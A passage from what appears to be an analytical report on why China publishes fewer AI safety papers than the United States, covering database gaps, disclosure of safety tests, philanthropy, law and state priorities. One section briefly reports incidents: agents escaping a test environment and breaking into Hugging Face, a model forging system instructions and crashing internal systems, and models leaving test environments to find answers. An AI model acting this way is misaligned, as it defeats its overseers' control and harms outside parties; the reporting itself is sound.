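At universities, low counts do reflect limited effort in one sense. Academics generally need to publish, so the small share of AI papers that concern safety is reasonable evidence that most AI researchers work on other things. A university's share of the world's safety papers is much weaker evidence of its effort. Carnegie Mellon's 1.1% would fall if a hundred other universities began to study safety, even if its own researchers worked just as hard.

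The number of papers a company publishes is, on its own, a weak measure of its safety effort. The Future of Life Institute lists no safety papers from either xAI or the Chinese developer Z.ai. Its reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But Z.ai told the institute that it logs all internal use of its models, looks for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs as they appear. The reviewers also credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products.

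## How much safety research is missed because it is in Chinese or unpublished?

China may do more AI safety research than the published counts indicate. Some of it may appear only in Chinese, in journals that foreign databases no longer cover, and companies may leave some of their research unpublished.

### How many missing papers would close the gap?

China would need another 5,057 safety papers from 2019 to 2024, or about 840 a year, to equal the American total in ETO's data. Those papers would raise its counted total by 75%. ETO's data would have to be missing 43% of all Chinese safety research for China to match that American total.

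Far fewer missing papers would be needed to make up the shortfall in 2024, the most recent year. If growth was steady, about 400 would be enough, roughly a fifth of the Chinese count. But growth was probably uneven, and the true shortfall for 2024 could be anywhere from zero to about 60%.

Missing papers can't so easily explain why safety makes up 1.5% of Chinese AI papers but 4.5% of American ones, because a database that misses Chinese safety papers also misses Chinese papers on every other AI subject. Suppose ETO lacks about 343,000 Chinese AI papers, three quarters as many as it counts, and 1.5% of them are about safety. Adding them would supply the 5,057 safety papers but leave safety's share of Chinese AI research at 1.5%. For that share to reach the American level, 8.6% of the missing papers would have to be about safety, nearly twice the American rate and about six times the rate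 among the Chinese papers ETO counts.

Chinese-language research seems unlikely to contain such a high share of safety papers. Law, policy and ethics seem the subjects most likely to be published only in Chinese, since their readers are mostly in China, and ETO's definition excludes most work on them in any language.

### Foreign access to Chinese journals

The main source of Chinese-language journal articles is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a commercial database. According to CSET's *Counting AI Research*, CSET included CNKI in its merged corpus of scholarly literature, alongside sources that were mostly in English. CSET later lost that coverage, which ETO blames on Chinese policies. The same gap affects Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which charts CSET's figures for a general audience.

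Individual scholars abroad have lost some access too. From April 2023, CNKI suspended many foreign institutions' access to several of its collections, including theses and conference proceedings. Its main journal collection largely stayed open, but a subscription that lets scholars read articles one at a time is of little use to an organisation that needs to count millions of records.

Many of the missing articles would probably satisfy ETO's rule that a paper must have an English title or abstract. Plenty of Chinese journals print English abstracts. For example, *China Research Spotlight*, a brochure from East View, which sells access to CNKI, describes an article on neural networks with a Chinese full text but an English abstract and indexing. If ETO had the records for such articles, its software could classify them like any others. ETO may therefore miss more Chinese research because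 it lost the records than because of its language rule, and it could recover some of that research without having to read Chinese.

### Which language do Chinese researchers choose?

For years, many Chinese universities gave cash bonuses or promotions for papers in journals indexed by the Science Citation Index, most of which are in English. The government moved to discourage this in February 2020, when the Ministry of Science and Technology told assessors that at least a third of the papers a researcher puts forward should, in principle, come from Chinese journals.

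However, the ministry favoured domestic journals with international influence, and many of those publish in English. It also recognised papers at top international conferences as high-quality work. AI researchers care more about conferences than most scientists do, and the leading AI conferences publish in English, so the 2020 rules probably shifted AI research into Chinese less than they did research in other fields.

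The best-known Chinese safety groups write for English readers. The papers on AgentDoG, AutoControl Arena and AIR, three recent Chinese projects on the safety of AI agents, are in English. So are all 812 Responsible AI papers that Stanford HAI credits to China for 2025, since they appeared at six English-language conferences.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a podcast host's visit, describes Chinese safety papers as close counterparts of Western ones. At one event he attended, presenters acknowledged prior work and inspiration from Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and other Western safety organisations. Researchers who follow the English-language field this closely have little reason to publish their best technical results where others in that field can't read them.

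Nobody appears to have measured what share of Chinese safety research is in English, and the evidence from leading groups may not apply to everyone else. ETO's broad definition also includes, for example, a provincial hospital's work on explaining a diagnostic model's output, which might well be published in a Chinese medical journal. Language is therefore likely to hide more of China's broadly defined safety research than of its frontier research.

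The effect on ETO's totals depends on how many Chinese AI papers the corpus lacks and how many of those concern safety, and neither number is known. The table shows some possibilities.

| Missing Chinese AI papers, compared with those counted | Safety share of the missing papers | Extra Chinese safety papers | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0 | 1.75 |
| A quarter as many | 0.7% | about 850 | 1.6 |
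| Half as many | 0.7% | about 1,700 | 1.4 |
| Half as many | 1.5% | about 3,400 | 1.2 |
| Three quarters as many | 1.5% | about 5,100 | 1.0 |

Safety is probably less common among the missing papers than the counted ones, because the most active safety researchers publish in English. Suppose ETO misses one Chinese AI paper for every two it counts, and safety is half as common among the missing ones. Including them would close about a third of the gap in total papers and lower safety's share of Chinese AI research from 1.5% to 1.2%.

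The estimate of a third is a guess and could be much too high or too low. But language is a poor explanation for the difference in rates, because ETO's comparison of 1.5% with 4.5% covers only papers with an English title or abstract. Among those papers, Chinese researchers still write about safety less often.

### Government reports and standards

Some of China's most informative safety work appears in Chinese-language reports rather than papers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched safety tests for AI models in April 2024 and has updated them regularly. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested seven language models and nine multimodal models (which also handle images or other media) against attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads.

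In July 2025, CAICT assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate when testers tried to induce it, but it did not name the model. CAICT anonymizes most of its published results, so a reader often can't tell which company has the problem, even after translating the report.

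CAICT tested AI agents for the second quarter of 2026 and found that their content was mostly acceptable, apart from some hallucinations, but that they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas, according to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*.

Chinese standards bodies also publish technical material on safety. In September 2026, the standards committee TC260 released a new version of China's AI safety governance framework, which warns that models may acquire resources without permission, deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do. These are central topics in frontier safety, but a search of English-language papers would miss the document.

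Chinese reports and standards can explain very little of the gap in paper counts. They are not scholarly articles, so ETO would normally leave them out in any language, just as it leaves out American companies' system cards. There are also too few of them to close the gap, which would take more than 800 safety reports a year from CAICT and its counterparts.

### Who translates Chinese safety research?

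A few newsletters make this material available in English. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI for ChinAI, and his readers vote on what he translates. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises technical papers, model tests and think-tank reports. One issue covered a major state-affiliated think tank's report, which acknowledged the risk of losing control of highly advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The China AI Bulletin tracks government filings and standards every two weeks.

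These translators are few, and they can't read everything. When Ding published a translation of the first half of CAICT's 2025 governance report, he asked readers to help translate the full text. He had earlier concluded in ChinAI's *Abandoned?* that CAICT was narrowing its safety tests. The original tests had included whether models sought power, but an update in early 2025 covered only hallucination. He later corrected himself when he found he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Ding is a specialist who reads Chinese and he still overlooked a major institute's work, so most foreign researchers will miss far more.

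Translations also don't show how many ordinary journal articles nobody translated, because translators choose documents that seem important or that their readers ask for.

Information about AI safety flows much more readily into China than out of it. ChinAI pointed out that CAICT's governance report cites Stanford's AI Index and a German research centre's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Cognitive Revolution describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read American discussion of AI safety every day and write a report on it. No American news outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at one of China's top universities. English-speaking readers may therefore underestimate Chinese safety work by more than ETO's figures do.

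### Safety tests of Chinese models

Safety research can also be missed because companies do not publish it in any language. In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis released a study of 857 models from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The study found published safety results for only 31 models (3.6%), according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Nine models (1.1%) had results available at or before launch.

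SemiAnalysis read the companies' model cards, release notes and technical reports for models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It looked for a measurement or substantive finding about a named model, on topics such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a company's general claim to have tested a model. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information but no specific result.

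The 3.6% disclosure rate may make Chinese companies look more secretive about their main models than they are. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report on the study, explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, its disclosure rate would be 12.5%, even though it had tested the version that matters most. SemiAnalysis also warned against ranking companies by their rates, because companies name and divide their models differently.

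This problem doesn't affect another of its findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately. DeepSeek, for instance, states that it evaluates safety and stages attacks on its own models, but outsiders can't check these tests without seeing the results.

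SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports or system cards for some of their major models, so their record on frontier models is clearly better. But they might still score well below 100% if someone counted every small or older model the same way.

### What do American companies disclose?

American companies also withhold a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

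Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Earlier, a company could earn a point for describing in general terms what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The companies had also prepared their own transparency reports in 2024, but in 2025 six of the 13 declined, so the researchers searched for their public information instead. Four of those six (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index.

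Among companies that appeared in both years, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between two and six each. The new questions affect these comparisons too, but at least one company, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, did become more secretive. It disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The nine American companies averaged 43 points, against 29 for Alibaba and DeepSeek. Two American firms that sell mainly to businesses, IBM with 95 and Writer with 72, account for most of this difference. Without them, the American average is about 31, barely above the Chinese average. Wan and colleagues caution that their questions may suit Western practice better. They also note that information on the Chinese companies was harder to find in English, though a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search.

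The contrast is sharper in risk disclosure, where the American companies met 38% of the criteria on average and the two Chinese companies met 10%. But only four of the 13 developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs) tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results when they released it. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not.

The Future of Life Institute found a similar division in July 2026, when it graded nine companies on how much information they share. Three leading American-owned companies scored much higher than the Chinese ones. Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D and DeepSeek a D-. Meta and xAI, which are also American, did little better than the Chinese companies, with a D+ and a D.

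### What happens when an AI agent misbehaves

The same three companies have a reputation for openness partly because they report their failures. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several security incidents involving their AI agents in 2026, though not always promptly. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI published its own account.

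Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, doubts that the public would learn of a similar incident in China. Regulations from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. US federal law has no comprehensive disclosure requirement either, but American companies have more freedom to speak. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found. It has since removed the list and now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

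Chinese companies can still be frank in their technical papers. DeepSeek reported that one of its models had reached the code-hosting site GitHub after other routes were closed to it, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems during early training. Alibaba compared how often its own model and competitors' models tried to leave a test environment to look for answers.

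Some of these findings appear in long papers about how a company built a model, with safety taking up only a few pages. ETO's classifier works on titles and abstracts, so it would probably miss them.

### Open models are not the same as open safety research

China's leading AI companies are more open than most of their American rivals in that they release the weights of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. These figures come from Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, which cautions that no single source can show how widely open models are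 used, because people can run them on their own computers.

The transparency index shows that a company can release a model's weights without explaining how it tested the model. The table gives the share of the index's criteria that six companies met on four subjects.

| Company | Basic facts about the model | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
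| DeepSeek | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Google | 0% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all released the weights of their flagship models, disclosed far more about the models themselves than about their risks, while Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse. Meta is American, which suggests that this pattern has more to do with how a company distributes its models than with its country.

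Open weights help safety research, but often the research is done by someone other than the model's developer. A university in California can study the inner workings of Alibaba's Qwen models without asking permission, and ETO will credit any resulting paper to the United States, so China's openness may add to the American count. CAICT, Concordia AI and foreign researchers can also run their own tests on open models, so a model may have been tested even if there are no test results from its developer.

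### Could unpublished company research explain the gap?

Only extraordinary secrecy could explain why China publishes fewer safety papers than the United States. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, the three Chinese companies in ETO's top ten, contributed to 363 papers between 2019 and 2024. They would need to have written about 14 unpublished papers for every published one to account for the gap of 5,057 papers.

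A more generous but still conceivable assumption is that all Chinese companies together held back 500 safety papers and American companies held back none. That would account for a tenth of the gap. But American companies also hold back research, and they publish more of it. If every company in ETO's top ten had one unpublished safety paper for each published one, counting the unpublished papers would widen the gap, because it would add 363 Chinese papers and 1,331 American ones.

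Chinese companies may also have little unpublished safety research. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's largest AI conference, found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority. A company that tests a chatbot for banned content may do a lot of safety work without producing anything that could become a paper. Outsiders also cannot count secret military research in either country.

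Unpublished work could matter much more when comparing companies' frontier safety research, because the numbers are small. The Future of Life Institute's list has only four such papers from Chinese companies, against 114 from the three leading American-owned ones. A few dozen unpublished papers at the Chinese companies would change that comparison considerably but barely affect the national totals.

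## Do money, careers and government priorities explain the difference?

Nick Corvino argued in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that a lack of money holds back AI safety work in China more than a lack of concern does. When he lived in Beijing, he met talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full time. But he saw no established career for them beyond underfunded doctoral study and a handful of positions, so they would eventually need other jobs. In San Francisco, Washington or London, the same interest can lead to a very well-paid career.

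His argument is about independent organisations, such as a small non-profit that spends years on an idea neither the government nor a leading AI company cares about yet. He does not claim that Chinese science as a whole is short of money. A general shortage would hold back every kind of AI research, and China publishes more AI papers than any other country. Safety makes up 1.5% of those papers, against 4.5% in the United States, and explaining that gap requires something that keeps money or people away from safety in particular.

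EconoTimes pointed out that the available figures do not show how much money independent safety groups in China receive. Corvino bases his case on his own conversations, two laws and national donation figures.

### What the two laws allow

China passed both laws in 2016. The Charity Law followed years of corruption scandals. It clarified the legal status of private giving and placed it under government supervision. The current text of the National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists science among the purposes a charity may serve. A charity must register with the civil affairs authorities, who normally have 30 days to decide, and must report every year on its finances and its cooperation with foreign organisations. It needs a further certificate to raise money from the public, but it can seek money from its own sponsors and council members as soon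 as it registers. In principle, a Chinese billionaire could set up a foundation for AI safety research.

In December 2023, the National People's Congress (2023) added the sentence in Article 4 that places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino quotes it as if it had been in the law from the start, but it took effect only in September 2024, so it can't explain why Chinese researchers published few safety papers before then. The sentence may only have put existing practice in writing, though. According to the *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2025) by ICNL, a centre that studies non-profit law, the Chinese leadership had seen civil society as a potential threat to its control and began reshaping it with a wave of legislation in 2016.

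Corvino thinks the Overseas NGO Law may matter more for AI safety. According to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*, the Ministry of Public Security drafted it. The police administer it. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016), a foreign foundation can fund work in mainland China in two ways. It can open an office there if a Chinese supervising organisation and then the police approve. Or it can run a temporary project with a Chinese partner, such as a state body or public institution, and send the money through the partner's bank account. A foundation that does neither is not allowed to pay anyone in China to act on its behalf. In serious cases, the police can detain those responsible, including Chinese recipients who knowingly took part, for up to ten days.

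After the law took effect, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home, according to research by Shawn Shieh that Corvino cites. That finding covers non-profits in general. AI safety had little foreign money to lose because it barely existed as a field in China in 2017, but the law may have kept foreign donors away later.

Corvino's argument leaves out an exception in Article 53 of the law, which places exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, science institutes and academic organisations under separate rules. Researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua should therefore be able to run a joint project without the police registration that an American foundation would need. Most of China's leading frontier safety groups are at universities, so the law probably restricts them less than it would restrict an independent non-profit.

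American policy also hinders contact with Chinese researchers. In March 2025, the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* predicts that it will discourage such contact.

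### Checking the donation figures

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, and American charities received $557 billion, or 27 times as much. These are Corvino's figures, and they match their sources. The Chinese total comes from a study by Tsinghua University and the data firm Yishan, reported in Liu's *Chinese charitable donations total 151b in 2023* (2025). The American total comes from Giving USA's *Giving reached a high in current dollars but did not outpace inflation* (2024).

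| | China, 2023 | United States, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $20.6 billion | $557.2 billion |
| Given by companies | 77% | 7% |
| Given by living individuals | 22% | 67% |
| Given by foundations | not listed | 19% |
| Received by education | 25% | 16% |
| Received by health | 37% | 10% |
| Received by scientific research | 10% | not listed |
| Received by religion | not listed | 26% |

The ratio of 27 between American and Chinese giving is a poor measure of money for research, because more than a quarter of American giving goes to religion. Without it, the ratio falls to about 20. The two totals also cover different things. The Chinese total counts donations to social organisations and the Red Cross, while the American total includes both gifts to foundations and grants by them, so it may count some money twice.

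Neither source gives a figure for AI safety. Chinese donors gave about $2 billion to scientific research. If 1% of that had gone to AI safety, the field would have received $20 million. One American safety non-profit raised more than that in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

In 2024 Chinese giving also fell for the fourth year in a row, to 126 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China's Corporate Giving Falls as Philanthropy Shifts Beyond Cash* (2026), which uses a different data series from the table. China's 100 leading philanthropists gave less that year than in almost any other year of the past decade (The Diplomat, *2024 Was a Dismal Year for Chinese Philanthropy*, 2025). American giving rose by 6.3% in 2024, to $592.5 billion (Giving USA, 2025).

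Universities were an exception to the decline. Caixin's *Mega Donations Push China's University Fundraising to Historic High* (2026) reports that their foundations received 12.2 billion yuan in large gifts in 2024, about 2.3 times as much as in 2023. Wealthy Chinese donors are therefore willing to fund the kind of institution that does most of the country's safety research. It is unknown whether any of this money reached safety researchers.

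### How much do Western donors give to AI safety?

Corvino estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety totals $250 million to $600 million a year. That was about right for 2025 but is already too low for 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, lists about $566 million in donations for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Some of the amounts are guesses, and a few count the same money twice.

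The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has alone passed the top of Corvino's range. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the second grant 12 days after the first conversation.

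Most of this money came too late to explain the published counts. ETO's data end in 2024, when Coefficient gave about a sixth of what it expects to give in 2026. The donations also pay for more than research papers, including training programmes, and not all of the donors and recipients are American.

Chinese researchers may eventually get some of this money. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, funds AI safety capacity in Asia, including China, but the three grantees that Manifund names are a European legal team, a safety centre in Singapore and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Astralis aims to mobilise around $100 million across all its work in 2026. Coefficient has advertised for grantmakers with a background in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

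### Does Beijing put development first?

The main rival explanation is that the Chinese government wants AI for economic growth and treats safety as secondary. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people for their study of Chinese AI safety policy and concluded that China's leaders had signalled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was innovation. Local governments in the country's three largest AI hubs have issued policies on advanced AI, mainly to speed up its development, with some provisions on ethics and testing.

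A government that funds AI to raise productivity should get many papers on computer vision and factory robots and relatively few on safety. This explanation therefore fits both parts of China's research output.

Beijing can put development first and still take the risks into account. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, technology policy analyst Kendra Schaefer argued that China takes AI risk seriously but refuses to accept that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view might pay for guardrails and monitoring but not for research that supports slowing AI development.

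Many Chinese AI researchers also distrust American talk of AI risk. In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post, widely read in China, that he works to make powerful AI cheap and open because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. Readers in Chinese technology forums mostly agreed, and some dismissed warnings of major AI risks as alarmism, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

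This is some evidence that belief matters more than Corvino allows, though people who comment on a viral post may not be typical. Liu himself fears that a few companies will monopolise advanced AI and that it will soon match his own skills, but these worries wouldn't lead him to write a paper on alignment.

The American government has not consistently prioritised AI safety either. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House adviser on China, told ChinaTalk that senior officials in the current Trump administration openly mocked AI safety until 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage a capable model could do. Western donors more than doubled their giving in the meantime. If the American government loses interest in a subject, researchers can apply to private foundations, whereas Chinese researchers have few funders besides the state. Government priorities may therefore affect research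 more in China, even when the two governments have similar priorities.

### Do content rules divert the effort?

Chinese law requires a lot of safety work from AI companies, but most of it concerns what a chatbot may say. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It must submit a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and its model must correctly answer or refuse thousands of test questions, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Regulators check, for instance, that the model won't describe Taiwan as an independent country.

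Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance hours on political and social content. Their safety teams may then have little time left for questions such as whether a model deceives its users.

The rules have also created a market for compliance services. ChinaTalk's writer posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors to prepare a filing. They quoted between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). Larger firms such as RealAI and BotSmart also sell testing and monitoring. Some local governments offer subsidies to companies that have filed successfully, which can cover the cost of filing.

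BotSmart estimates China's AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024. ChinaTalk was sceptical, and a rough calculation supports its doubts. China has had a little over 6,000 filings. If vendors had prepared all of them at the highest price quoted, the total would be about 480 million yuan, or half a percent of BotSmart's figure. If the market is as large as BotSmart estimates, most of the spending must be on something other than help with filings.

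Paid compliance work could lower the number of papers by giving people with the right skills jobs in which they have no reason to publish. But compliance work and research can also support each other. RealAI sells compliance services and publishes AI safety research, and its customers' money presumably helps fund both.

The timing suggests that content rules did not cause the national gap. China introduced its generative AI rules in 2023, but the gap already existed in 2019 and had narrowed in relative terms by 2024. The rules may well explain what safety teams at Chinese companies work on, but these companies publish too few papers to have much effect on the national count.

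### Safety as a job for the state

In China, the organisations with the most resources for AI safety are government bodies or depend on government support. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identified five promising equivalents of foreign AI safety institutes: CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, the standards committee TC260, BAAI and a Tsinghua institute that studies international AI governance. Corvino stresses that safety is not the main focus of any of the largest ones. BAAI, for example, also trains its own models, so its safety research has to compete with model training for money and staff.

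One vice-chair of TC260's working group on AI safety comes from a police research institute, and another comes from a body that evaluates IT security. The group's priorities for 2026 include agents and guardrails as well as data security and the protection of personal information, according to Concordia AI. A group like this can influence every AI company in China, but it offers few jobs and produces standards instead of papers.

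Chinese companies seem to accept this division of labour. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, left his visit in July 2026 with the impression that a company would be overstepping if it published its own safety standards. That would help explain why Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul had not published the risk frameworks they promised.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad, is an example of how this model works without new money. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. But according to AI Frontiers, in the autumn of 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

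CnAISDA offers some support for each explanation. It has no money, as Corvino would expect. Its name includes "development", and one of its members is a government centre for industrial development with little previous connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suspect the centre may be there to balance the members concerned with safety. CnAISDA also leaves the actual work to existing state-backed institutions.

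The lack of a budget is weaker evidence than it looks, however. CnAISDA's members have their own staff and budgets, and some test models. Singer and colleagues see a political reason for the network, since it let the government avoid choosing between rival institutions. Canada and France also built their safety institutes out of existing organisations. CnAISDA can do its diplomatic work without employing researchers. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports, for example, that it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai.

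The Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Lab, two of China's leading publishers of safety research, are state-backed, so state responsibility for safety does not have to mean few papers. Reliance on the state better explains why China has so few independent safety organisations than why it has fewer papers.

### Why the United States started ahead

American safety research began early and has drawn on wealthy donors, leading AI companies and strong universities. These advantages have reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

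A few donors supply most of the money. Coefficient Giving accounted for 72% of the donations that Manifund lists for 2025, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn established another of the main funds. This supports Corvino's remark that one or two of China's 539 billionaires could pay for a sizeable field, since that is roughly what happened in the West.

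Labenz believes that essentially the whole Western field grew out of small groups that persuaded a rich patron to support an unpopular idea. He found no such sector in China, where university researchers on ordinary academic career paths do the equivalent work. One professor with many safety publications was surprised to hear that Americans discuss the probability of an AI catastrophe over lunch.

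China's own safety community formed later. According to Singer and colleagues, it began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. A late start would lower China's total for 2019 to 2024 even if the country had enough money and interest by 2024, because a field needs time to train researchers who can supervise others.

Under ETO's broad definition, the American lead is about 840 papers a year, and philanthropy probably explains little of it. Roughly 600 people worked full time on technical safety in 2025. Even if all of them had been American and had worked in the field throughout the period, each would have had to write 1.4 papers a year, without sharing any papers with one another, to account for the lead. There were fewer in earlier years, not all were American and many worked for companies. Five of the ten institutions with the most safety papers are American universities.

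### Do a few companies carry the American lead?

Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution thinks most of the reported American lead over China in making models safe to use would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were left out of the comparison. He bases this on work by Concordia AI, which scores 47 leading models for capability and safety, and by Adam Gleave of the American non-profit FAR.AI, who studies how easily people can get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic sponsored the episode but was not the source of this evidence.

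The same is not true of research papers. Neither company can have more than 76 AI safety papers in ETO's data, so removing both would lower the ratio of American to Chinese papers from 1.75 to no lower than 1.72. Removing Google as well would lower it to about 1.67.

Even in frontier safety, these companies write only a small part of what the English-speaking countries publish. Labenz estimates that those countries publish from 50 to a few hundred papers a month, compared with 50 to 60 in China. The Future of Life Institute's list has about four a month from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined in early 2026. That would be at most 8% of the English-speaking total, though the institute's criteria may be narrower than Labenz's.

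AI companies also influence safety research through the wealth they generate. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI. Employees of the leading companies also donate, and Manifund expects $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. If the value of AI companies collapsed, American safety research could lose much of its private funding and its best-paid jobs at the same time.

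### Chinese papers grew without the donations

China's monthly output of frontier safety papers rose nearly tenfold between 2023 and April 2026. Charitable giving fell during part of that period, and no large Chinese donor to AI safety is known. The growth evidently did not require philanthropy, which is the strongest reason to doubt that donor money is the main limit on Chinese papers.

Corvino acknowledges that technical research is growing. His claim is about who can do the research and which questions they can ask, so the growth does not refute it. A professor at Tsinghua with a salary and students can write more safety papers without a donor, but a graduate who wants to start an independent institute needs one. With donors, technical research might also have grown faster.

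China's public funding is large enough to replace private money. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, has 41.86 billion yuan (about $6.15 billion) for grants in 2026, about 6% more than it spent in 2025, according to CGTN (2026). This budget is nearly three times what Chinese donors gave to scientific research in 2023. If the foundation put 1% of the budget into AI safety, the field would have more than $60 million a year.

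Some of this money already goes to subjects close to safety. In 2025, the foundation invited proposals for research on explainable and generalisable AI (available in English as CSET's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*). The programme has "explainable" in its title, but it also encourages uses of AI in physics, biology and materials science, so it can evidently spend a lot of money on work other than explainability. It continued in 2026, when its topics included neural networks with built-in geometric symmetry, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026).

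The foundation also expects to give about 12,000 more grants to young scientists in 2026, an increase of over 50% (Li, 2026, *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026*). This could ease the shortage of careers, but the grants cover all the sciences. The foundation approved only about 12% of applications to its general programme in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects*. An applicant with an unusual idea about AI safety presumably also has to convince reviewers from established fields.

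These increases came too late to explain growth up to the spring of 2026, because grants take time to produce papers. But they show that the Chinese state could pay for much more safety research. The shortage of money for safety in China is therefore largely a result of government priorities, so it makes little sense to treat funding and priorities as competing explanations there.

New jobs are also appearing outside the universities. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. Tsinghua has opened an AI safety hub meant to emulate Constellation in California and LISA in London, centres where safety researchers work side by side. Western funders have the opposite problem from the one Corvino describes. Coefficient Giving finds that it has more promising projects than people to work on them.

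### Japan, India and Germany

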